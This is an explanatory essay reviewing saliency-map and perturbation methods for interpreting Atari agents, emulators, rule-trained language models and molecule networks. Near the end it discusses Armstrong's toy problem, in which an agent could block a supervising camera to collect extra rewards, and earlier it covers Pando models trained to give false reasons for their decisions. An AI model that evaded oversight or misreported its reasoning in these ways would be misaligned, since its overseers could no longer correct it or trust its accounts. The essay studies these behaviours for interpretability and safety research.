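*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method. Its agents receive the current frame in greyscale, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels, and have a recurrent memory of 256 numbers. The network outputs a value estimate and one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

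To score the screen position $(i,j)$, the researchers first make a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the current frame $I_t$. They mix the copy into the original through a mask $M$, a soft-edged spot centred on $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of five pixels:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\bigl(1-M(i,j)\bigr)+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The frame loses detail only around $(i,j)$. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out and the network gets less exact information about its position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

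The researchers then run the network on the original and on the altered frame. The policy score is half the squared change in the logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ is every frame so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a blur in the current frame only. A second score uses the value estimate in place of the logits. The researchers compute both scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, 256 positions in all, and enlarge each grid of scores to the size of the screen. They draw the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

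Some consequences of the formula are easy to miss in the finished picture. Blurring a patch of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so empty space scores zero even when the agent's choice depends on its being empty. The score also adds up changes for all actions, including ones the agent would never choose. If a blur raised each of $n$ logits by the same amount $c$, the score would be $nc^2/2$, even though the softmax probabilities would stay the same. The blur changes only the current frame, so the agent's memory of earlier frames stays intact.

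The agent's memory may complicate Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of Pong. Their agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. That may be right, but the memory can also carry the ball's path from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball in one frame removes nothing the agent doesn't already have. This would be another case of hidden redundancy, between the present and the past. The opponent's paddle could also substitute for the ball, since it follows the ball. Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory by shrinking its contents by 1%. This affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle,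 though they concede that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

Their other readings are similar. In Space Invaders, the map highlighted a single alien before the agent shot at it, and they inferred that the agent was aiming rather than firing at random. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a ball that gets through a gap in the wall can clear many bricks from above. The value map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames, and they inferred that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

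Maps were also useful for studying weak agents. An agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly showed little sensitivity to the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and they noticed that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. This would be true even if they had misread the map.

### Hint pixels and a test on people

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose grounds for acting they already knew. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode a strong expert agent's most probable action in one-hot form. New agents trained to copy the expert could do so by reading the hints. Control agents received the same training with random hints, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps showed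 a clear difference between them in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

People hope an explanation will catch an agent that does well for the wrong reason, so this result counts in favour of the method. But the case was easy, because the hint had a fixed place and a known meaning, and the researchers knew where to look. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* notes that they verified their maps only in this case, where they had planted the feature themselves.

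They also surveyed 31 students. (Greydanus gives the number as 30 in a blog post, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of students only if there were 31.) The students watched a control agent and a hint-reading agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and said each time which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
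|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The maps seem to have helped, although the net gain was seven people and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. With maps, 21 students said that the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore recognized what the hint-reading agent relied on and still did not conclude that it was less robust.

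Other tests on people gave weaker results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that object maps, which score whole objects instead of patches, helped people predict Pac-Man's moves no better than plain screenshots did. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people on an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better than the control group only if they had both saliency maps and bars that divided the predicted reward into types. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that user studies may measure how convincing a map looks rather than how well it reflects the agent's reasoning.

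### Forty-six claims, three with further tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers to see what researchers had been inferring from such maps. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) went on to explain the behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) had any further experimental support.

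Two of those three claims came from Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to a familiar route, and the agent went past without collecting it. When they inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear it. The third claim came from Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned that its submarine has to surface for air. They ran several games and found that the agent died mostly of suffocation.

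The survey includes a contrary claim by Nikulin and colleagues about a different Seaquest agent. In their maps, attention gathered around the oxygen bar as it ran low, and the submarine rose to refill. Both claims could be true because the agents differ. But nobody changed the oxygen bar in the Nikulin study to see whether the submarine would respond.

Some claims could not be tested at all. For example, it is hard to say what observation would count against the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form for such claims: certain named things are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A claim in this form could at least be shown to be false.

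### Changing the picture and changing the game

The main theoretical point in Atrey and colleagues' work is a diagram of causes:

game state → pixels → logits → action → next game state

The game draws its state, such as the position of the ball and the remaining bricks, as pixels, so in ordinary play the pixels change only because the state has changed. A blur changes the pixels directly, without changing the state.

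Blurring part of the screen causes two problems. First, the altered image may be an invalid input, such as a screen with a half-dissolved ball, so the scores have the same weakness as in the one-hot corridor. Second, the blur need not change anything a person would name, since the ball is still in the same place and every brick is still there. The score therefore measures how the blur affects the agent, while the analyst usually wants to know how moving the ball would affect it.

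The same pixels can represent several concepts at once. A dark patch in the Breakout wall means that a brick is missing and points have been earned, and it may also be the start of a tunnel. A high sensitivity score for the patch does not show which of these matters to the agent.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters only the pixels, as a blur does. A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game state but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring the wall, which leaves the tunnel intact. A "fat-hand" intervention alters relevant things besides its target. For example, teleporting the player's character changes its distance from everything else on the board.

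Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Space Invaders and the maze game Amidar as *Toybox*, which lets researchers pause a game, change its state and resume. Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and made three types of map for the altered states: gradient maps, the blur maps introduced by Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, which hide one object at a time behind the background colour.

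### Moving the tunnel

Their first experiment examined tunnels in Breakout. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay bright on the map wherever it was. They shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways. The tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not reappear. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, so the map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

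This undermines the inference but not necessarily the map, because a correct sensitivity score should vary if the tunnel affects the next move from only some positions. In this test, Atrey and colleagues measured brightness and not where the ball went, so an agent could in principle fail it and still steer the ball into every tunnel.

Tosch and colleagues tested whether a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. For each brick in turn, they removed the rest of its column, so that only that brick blocked the tunnel, and recorded how long the agent took to hit it. An agent that aims at tunnels should do about equally well on the left and the right. This agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and the column to its left somewhat more slowly, while most of the other bricks took longer, with little difference between them. When the researchers watched it play, the ball went to the same predictable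 places whatever the board looked like. The experiment gives direct evidence about aiming without a saliency map, but it tested only one agent, trained with a different algorithm from the one Atrey and colleagues used, so other Breakout agents may behave differently.

### Altering the score and moving the enemies

In Amidar, the player has to travel every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. On the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations: the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, since the game always unfolds the same way.

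The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes affected the agent's reward over time, typically because the agent died early. The score's brightness on the maps followed almost the same course as in normal play. They then correlated how far the reward and the brightness each departed from normal.

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
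|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The object-map correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one were statistically insignificant, but in their own table three of the four have p-values well below the usual threshold. This makes little difference to the argument, because with 1,000 time steps even a weak correlation can pass a significance test, and the steps of a game are not independent of each other. The largest correlation in the table, 0.286, accounts for about 8% of the variation. Even that may be partly an artefact, because the researchers set the brightness to zero once an agent had died.

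Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience does not determine behaviour, since much the same map can accompany quite different play. That is fair, but the maps were useful here because they drew attention to the score, which few people would have suspected, and changing the score did harm the agent's play. The maps could not show how the agent used the score. If it looks up its moves by the score, the score works much like an accidental hint pixel, but the experiment does not establish that it does. A score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play, so unfamiliar screens may have caused some of the harm, even though the game drew every digit properly.

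In the last experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested their impression from watching the maps that enemies looked brighter when they were close to the player, which would suggest that the agent attends to nearby threats. In 1,000 frames of play, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the object maps ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero.

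They report no correlation for the blur maps either, but the figures in their appendix are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five correlations were negative, between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies were somewhat brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.126). The impression therefore had some basis in the blur maps, but distance itself seems to explain little of the difference in brightness. The cause could be something else that changes as enemies approach, such as the part of the maze they are in.

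None of this shows that the agent ignores enemies. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching Amidar that its enemies move in fixed loops. An agent that has memorised a safe route through those loops would avoid enemies without reacting to their distance. One could test for this by changing how the enemies move. Tosch and colleagues built versions of the game in which the enemies wander at random or chase the player.

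### The choice of blur and of output

Atrey and colleagues tested what people infer from maps. Huber and colleagues used agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout to test whether the maps are accurate in a narrower sense.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a great deal. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when only the output layer was random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. Using black patches instead of blurs did not help, but the maps changed far more when only the chosen action was scored. This suggests that the original method's sum over all actions is a weakness in practice as well as in theory.

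In another test, the researchers covered the whole frame with either black or random pixels, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest on the map. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured two outputs, the value estimate and the advantage of the chosen action over the others. No method did well in all four combinations. SARFA, a method that measures effects specific to the chosen action, scored 1.7 for the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.06 for a random map. When the hidden pixels were random, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. Changing SARFA's own perturbation from black to noise roughly reversed this pattern.

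A map shows an agent's sensitivity to one kind of disturbance, chosen by the analyst. It also depends on which of the agent's outputs is measured. Most of the methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, which is a good indicator of the current state's value, but SARFA did not do so in any map the researchers examined. A highlighted score may therefore reflect the agent's forecast of reward more than its choice of move.

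### Attention trajectories

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts most of these criticisms and tries to rescue the maps by using them differently. Instead of interpreting individual frames, Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average over a fixed set $X$ of 50 inputs:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{p\in P_o} S_p(x)$$

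Here $P_o$ is the set of pixels that belong to object $o$, and $S_p(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$. The resulting profile gives each object a share of what they call attention. They repeat the measurement throughout training, compare many agents under controlled conditions, and test their interpretations by changing the game. They mainly compute saliency with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They also repeat the main Atari comparisons with gradients, smoothed gradients and blurs.

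In Breakout, they compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. Early on, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn values for actions, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

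This suggests that changing the look of the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more than the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above, which involved a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

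The two groups of algorithms differ in many ways, so something other than attention to bricks could explain the result. A further experiment makes this less likely. DQN stores past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. With small buffers, DQN agents gave the bricks about 25% of their attention instead of 60%, and they coped better with the colour change. However, this comparison used only three agents per buffer size, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

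The researchers used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball affected the reward, and in another the agent also earned points for returning the second. They gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had the larger share of attention, and swapping the colours did not change this. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still sometimes went for it, as their profiles had suggested.

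A third case, a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons, is less convincing. Agents trained with buttons that moved around paid more attention to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones. The researchers suggest that the fixed-button agents had come to rely on body position, much like muscle memory. But the moving-button agents had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the fixed-button agents, so the difference in attention may come partly from comparing poor agents with good ones. The difference was also not statistically conclusive when the researchers repeated the analysis with gradients.

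The profiles are stronger evidence than single frames. Averages over many agents are much harder to cherry-pick, and comparing agents on the same inputs cancels some of the saliency method's biases, which are considerable. In the custom Pong game, gradient and blur maps put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. Doubling the size of the ball also raised its share of saliency in untrained networks, so the raw size of a share is hard to interpret by itself. Differences between agents that see the same screen are more informative, and in Breakout one such difference led to a falsifiable prediction that held.

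The profiles do not support the explanations that researchers used to draw from maps. The colour test shows that DQN agents depend on how the bricks look, but not whether they recognise a tunnel or aim at one. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are hard to label as objects, and Atrey and colleagues' tunnel and enemy experiments were about relations. The method also needs someone to specify in advance which pixels belong to which object. For moving objects in the Atari games, the researchers took positions from the console's memory using labels that Anand and colleagues had compiled, so the names came from outside the agent.

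Researchers still have to change the game to get evidence that an agent depends on something, and they can do that without a map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents performed worse on most of 32 variations of 17 Atari games, although the variations were designed to make the tasks simpler. A map can suggest which change to try first. This saves little work in Breakout, where the screen has only about five kinds of object and a researcher could alter each in turn. It would save more in a game with hundreds of objects to test, provided the bright regions correspond to things the researcher knows how to change.

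## Tests on systems whose true workings are known

Except for the agents trained on hint pixels, nobody knew beforehand how the Atari agents chose their moves. When a map and an experiment disagreed, the map might have been wrong, or people might have misread it. Researchers can get around this by trying the same kinds of method on a system they already understand and comparing the result with the right answer. They have done this with a processor chip, and have since built an Atari console and a set of language models for the purpose.

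### Disabling transistors in a processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor nearly identical to the one in the Atari 2600. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and a simulation based on this wiring runs real games. Engineers also understand the chip at every level. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between the registers that store them and the arithmetic unit that adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

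In the experiment closest to sensitivity analysis, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on permanently. They then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and checked whether each game drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to draw a frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

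(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording say it is grossly misleading to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" when disabling it stops only that game, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. Suppose disabling a transistor makes one adder lose the carry whenever both of its bits are 1. A game that adds two ones in that position before its first frame may crash, while a game that doesn't will start normally. The game that crashes does need the transistor and the others don't, but only because of the numbers each game happens to add, so the result is weak evidence of what the transistor does or whether another game would need it.

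The test was also coarse, since a game that drew one frame and then crashed counted as unharmed. Forcing a transistor on does little if it is nearly always on anyway, and disabling one part at a time can't reveal parts that can take over for each other. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) disabled the nodes and links of a small game-playing network both one at a time and in groups, on the grounds that functions often arise from several elements interacting.

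Methods that only observe the chip did no better. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and none has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some components matched the clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information, and matches found by probes call for the same caution.

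Jonas and Kording suggest that a fault would have been much easier to interpret if they had controlled the program and made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also suggest that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contains them. Both approaches require an idea of what to look for, which 3,510 test results do not provide.

### A console with gradients

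Jonas and Kording could not have used gradients on the chip, because it works in bits and a bit cannot change by a tiny amount. *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, from June 2026, introduces two emulators of the whole console that run the original games exactly but also supply a derivative at each step, including steps that have no useful derivative of their own.

Reading memory is the easy part. If the memory holds the bytes $r_0, r_1, \dots$ and the program asks for address $a$, the emulator computes

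$$r_a=\sum_i [\,i=a\,]\,r_i$$

where the bracket is 1 for the requested address and 0 for every other. The answer is the same as in an ordinary read. But it is now a weighted sum, so it has a derivative of 1 with respect to the requested byte and 0 with respect to the rest. Chaining such derivatives together lets a researcher ask which byte of a game cartridge influences a given pixel.

Branches are harder. A branch instruction makes the program jump ahead by δ places if some condition holds, and otherwise continue with the next instruction at address $p$. The emulator replaces this yes-or-no choice with a smooth gate:

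$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},\qquad p_{\text{soft}}=p+g\,\delta$$

$z$ is 1 if the condition holds and −1 if it does not, and α sets how sharp the gate is. With α = 6, the gate turns a jump of 10 places into one of 9.975, which does not lead to a usable address. So the emulator makes the exact jump of 10 when it runs the program and uses the smooth formula only when it computes derivatives. This is called a straight-through estimator.

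The researchers proved that the differentiable mode produces the same values as the ordinary mode at every step. They also compared both emulators with the one DeepMind released alongside its early Atari agents. On all 64 games, the memory matched exactly over the 30 frames compared after start-up, and the screen matched exactly over 60 frames, which is about a second of play at most.

The true derivative of a branch is zero or undefined, so the emulator substitutes the derivative of the smooth gate with respect to $z$, which is $\alpha g(1-g)\delta$. For the jump of 10 places, this is about 2.1 if α is 2, 0.15 if α is 6 and 0.0000004 if α is 20, although the program runs identically in all three cases. The choice of α could therefore change whether a byte that acts through a branch ranks above one that does not. The researchers accordingly call these "surrogate" gradients.

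Their one demonstration uses Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon left and right. The plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, so a saliency map would show the joystick as having no effect. This happens because the cannon's column is a whole number that selects where to draw it, and the stored selection provides no derivative for a change of column. The researchers added a sampler that blends neighbouring columns, so a fractional shift changes the pixels smoothly. With it, all of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. They also computed how each joystick direction affects a move to the right, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

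These answers are correct, but the researchers had to know where the gradient was lost before they could restore it. They put the sampler on the cannon's position, so the gradient unsurprisingly landed on the cannon. Someone who knew nothing about the console could have learned the same thing by pushing the joystick and watching the screen.

The researchers describe the console as a foundation for testing explanations, but they have not yet ranked any explanation methods on it or studied a trained agent. An agent that plays on the console would be a separate network, so knowing every transistor in the console would not show how the agent chooses its moves.

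### Language models with planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow known rules and compared explanation methods on them. They started from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained copies of it to answer yes or no to a description with ten named fields. The three scenarios were deciding whether to buy a car, based on fields such as brand, colour, price and horsepower, choosing a film, and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each copy learned a randomly drawn decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields, and the researchers kept only copies that followed their tree at least 95% of the time.

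They also varied how the models learned to explain their decisions. Some learned to give the true reason after the answer, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false reason based on fields that the rule ignores. They trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree sizes and three kinds of explanation, for a total of 720.

The test was to work out a model's rule from ten of its decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the ten cases, the model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability method for those cases. It wrote down a rule, and a second language model, GPT-4.1, applied the rule to 90 further cases. Zhong and colleagues measured how often this predicted the original model's answer. They also compared the fields in the guessed rule with the true ones, using the F1 score:

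$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of guessed fields that belong to the true rule, and $R$ is the share of true fields that the guess includes. If the rule uses four fields and the guess includes two of them and nothing else, the score is 67%.

The gradient method starts from the difference Δ between the network's outputs for "yes" and "no". A language model represents each word or piece of a word, called a token, as a list of numbers $e_t$. The researchers computed the gradient of Δ with respect to each list, took its length, and added up the tokens that belong to a field $f$:

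$$S_f=\sum_{t\in f}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert$$

A variant called relevance patching, or RelP, changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network. The logit lens instead reads intermediate activations as if they were the final output, to see which words they favour. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another and the answer. For models that had learned no explanation, the averages were:

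| Information added to the ten decisions | Accuracy on new cases | F1 for the fields |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| The model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The margins of error are about two points for accuracy and three or four for F1. RelP and gradients clearly helped to identify the fields. They improved the predictions less, because a rule also needs the right thresholds, such as a particular price. Asking the models for their reasons worked best when they had learned to give true ones, with an accuracy of 81.8%. When they had learned to give false reasons, accuracy fell to 73.1% with asking, worse than with no extra information, but was still 78.7% with RelP.

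Zhong and colleagues also checked the scores directly, without GPT-5.1. For each field of the car scenario, they measured how well its score separated models whose rule used that field from models whose rule did not. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RelP averaged 0.90 and gradients 0.85, while the sparse-autoencoder scores were between 0.50 and 0.51.

This measure compares the same field across different models, whereas someone explaining one model has to compare its fields with each other, which is harder. Price had a higher average gradient score in models that ignored it (45.6) than condition (new or used) had in models that relied on it (34.5). Adding up the scores of a field's tokens may be part of the problem. Among fields that the rule ignored, the average RelP score rose with the number of digits, from 2.7 for the number of seats to 3.4 for miles per gallon, 6.9 for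 horsepower, 7.1 for the year and 7.3 for price.

Scores for single decisions could also mislead. One model based its answers on fuel economy alone, saying "yes" only when it was low. In its "no" decisions, miles per gallon had by far the highest RelP score, at around 30 to 43. But in a "yes" decision about a car with 30 miles per gallon, that field scored 2.5 and came fourth, behind price at 6.5. In another "yes" decision, it did not reach the top four. The average over all ten decisions still put miles per gallon first. Perhaps the network answers "yes" by default and switches to "no" when it detects high fuel economy.

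The sparse autoencoders failed differently. Another program had generated written descriptions of their features, such as "describing condition" or "car brands and models". Many of these features were active whenever the text was about a car, whether or not the rule used the field in question. In one version of the method, the descriptions of the active features mentioned condition 123 times on average when the rule used it and 110 times when it did not. Ranking the features by gradient removed the general car features, but the descriptions of those that remained hardly ever mentioned a field. In one example, the highest-ranked features included one described as "scientific terminology and references".

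The score depends on what the descriptions mention, so it would miss a feature that carries the decision but is badly described. The autoencoders were also built for the original Gemma model, before Zhong and colleagues trained it on the rules. They mixed general text into the training of some models to keep them closer to the original, but this did not help the method. An automated search through 78 ways of combining tools also tried sparse-autoencoder features, attention weights and probes, and discarded them all. A better autoencoder might still work, but these were published tools, and a good deal of effort went into using them.

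The simplest form of sensitivity analysis did better than the competing methods, although it was not part of the comparison. Zhong and colleagues used it to confirm which fields a model relied on. They gave one field 10,000 random values while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the model's answer changed more than 1% of the time. This recovered the planted fields, in a setting where every random value was a valid input and every field had a name. The competing methods were useful only because they worked from just ten decisions.

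The models in this test learned from labelled examples rather than from reward, so they are not reinforcement-learning agents. Each decision is a single yes or no about facts stated in the text. It does not affect what the model sees next, and the model does not need to remember earlier steps.

### Is it enough for each unit to have a meaning?

One explanation of these results is that sensitivity analysis works when each scored unit has a meaning of its own, as a field such as price does. A transistor has an exact electrical function, but that function doesn't correspond to anything in Donkey Kong.

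Pando shows that this idea needs correcting. It takes gradients with respect to the numbers that represent each token, and those numbers are individually as opaque as any learned code. The method worked because the researchers knew which tokens belonged to which field and could combine the scores. The group that receives the final score therefore needs a meaning, even if the individual numbers have none.

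Knowing what an input means does not guarantee a useful sensitivity score. The sparse autoencoders' features had descriptions, and a joystick direction is very easy to name, yet the scores for both were useless. The descriptions identified what each feature responds to, not whether the decision depends on it. The joystick's gradient was zero because the method measured a tiny change, and the joystick can only move in whole steps.

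Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, offer a cleaner test, since the scored units are atoms, which always have names, and only the network's arithmetic varies. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one particular group of atoms in a molecule. Each network has two versions that differ only in the last step: one returns the strongest match in the molecule, while the other combines all matches into an output that cannot exceed 1. Neither version made any errors on millions of real molecules.

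The scores nevertheless depended heavily on the version. Integrated gradients ranked the right atoms above all others in every test molecule for one of the 14 networks with the first ending, and for 11 with the second. Plain gradients, by contrast, did well with the first ending, except on molecules with several matches, where they gave a high score to only one match. Their scores fell sharply with the second ending, because the output stops changing once it reaches its limit.

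Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt one network so that it passed redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. It still gave the same answers for real molecules, but integrated gradients now also credited atoms outside the group. The method evaluates the network at inputs between all zeros and the actual molecule, such as half a carbon atom, where the two networks can differ, much like the two networks for the one-hot corridor. Matuszek and colleagues stress that hand-built examples show such failures are possible but don't measure how often they occur in trained networks.

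Naming the unit makes a score understandable, but the score is reliable only if the method makes changes that can really occur and are large enough to affect the decision. Resampling Pando's fields met both conditions, and pushing the joystick would too.

None of these studies varied only the meaning of the units. Zhong and colleagues changed their descriptions from prose to a list of fields and values, and the ranking of the methods mostly held, but the fields kept their names. A stricter test would scramble the fields as the corridor example scrambles its bits, for instance by mixing a car's colour with its seat type in one entry, and then check whether people could still tell from the scores that a model decides by colour.

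## Grid-world agents whose objects are coded as numbers

The writer Gwern Branwen built a very small agent for a grid world that, like MiniGrid, gives each kind of object an arbitrary number. He described the agent in *DQN agent in toy control problem*.

### A robot that pushes blocks

Stuart Armstrong devised the problem in 2015 to show how an agent might get around human supervision. A robot on a 5-by-7 board can push six blocks towards a hole in the bottom right corner, but its designers want only one block there. A camera watches the bottom row, and the game restarts when a block enters the hole, unless another block in that row obstructs the camera's view. In Branwen's version, each block that enters the hole earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, so a robot could obstruct the camera first and then collect several rewards.

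The agent uses the DQN algorithm to learn a value for each action. It receives the board as 35 numbers, with 0 for an empty square, 1 for a block and 2 for the robot, so the robot's input value is twice a block's. There are 3<sup>35</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible lists, but only about 59 million contain one robot and at most six blocks. Changing entries at random would almost always give an invalid board, and moving a block requires changing the entries for both its old square and its new one.

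Branwen reports that within 3,000 actions the agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole. By 30,000 actions it seemed to push a block into the bottom row first, but Branwen adds that "it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking". *AI Risk Demos*, another of Branwen's pages, says more definitely that the agent learns the unintended strategy after perhaps 100,000 trials. But a commenter on Armstrong's later post, *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, tried to make the demo behave deceptively and found that the intended policy was the best one under its rules.

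The commenter may well be right. At the start, the robot is in the top right corner with a block directly below it, and three moves down push that block into the hole. This earns about 0.27 per move (0.8 ÷ 3). The game then restarts from the same position. If the learning algorithm treats the restart as an ordinary step, getting caught carries no penalty, so the robot can repeat the three moves forever, and covering the camera first only adds moves.

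A block in the bottom row also has an innocent explanation, since that row is one of the routes to the hole. High sensitivity scores for the bottom row would fit both accounts. Switching off the camera would not separate them either, because the camera is not among the 35 numbers, so a trained policy would make the same moves on the same boards. Three other tests would be more informative:

- Start games with a block already in the bottom row. A policy that depends on the covered camera should push another block into the hole from above, while a policy that follows a fixed routine should push a second block down first.
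- Compare a block in the bottom left corner with one on the square beside it. Under Branwen's written rules, the camera check leaves out that corner, so only the second block prevents a restart.
- Train new agents without the camera. If they also push a block down first, the camera isn't the reason.

The first test resembles an experiment in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021). Agents had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed and could be opened with a key. One agent had trained with both open and closed doors, the other only with closed ones. Both nearly always got the reward. When the researchers set the door open, the first agent took the key with a probability of 0.513 and the second with a probability of 0.996. The second agent therefore took the key whether or not it needed it. The first was more likely to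 take the key when it needed it, but still took an unnecessary key about half the time, perhaps because the key was sometimes on its route.

Such tests don't require interpreting the network's numbers. But Déletang and colleagues point out that someone has to think of the right hypothesis and experiment, which takes ingenuity and a lot of work. Looking inside the network might suggest hypotheses, if the encoding doesn't prevent us from interpreting what we find.

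### An obstacle as three quarters of a goal

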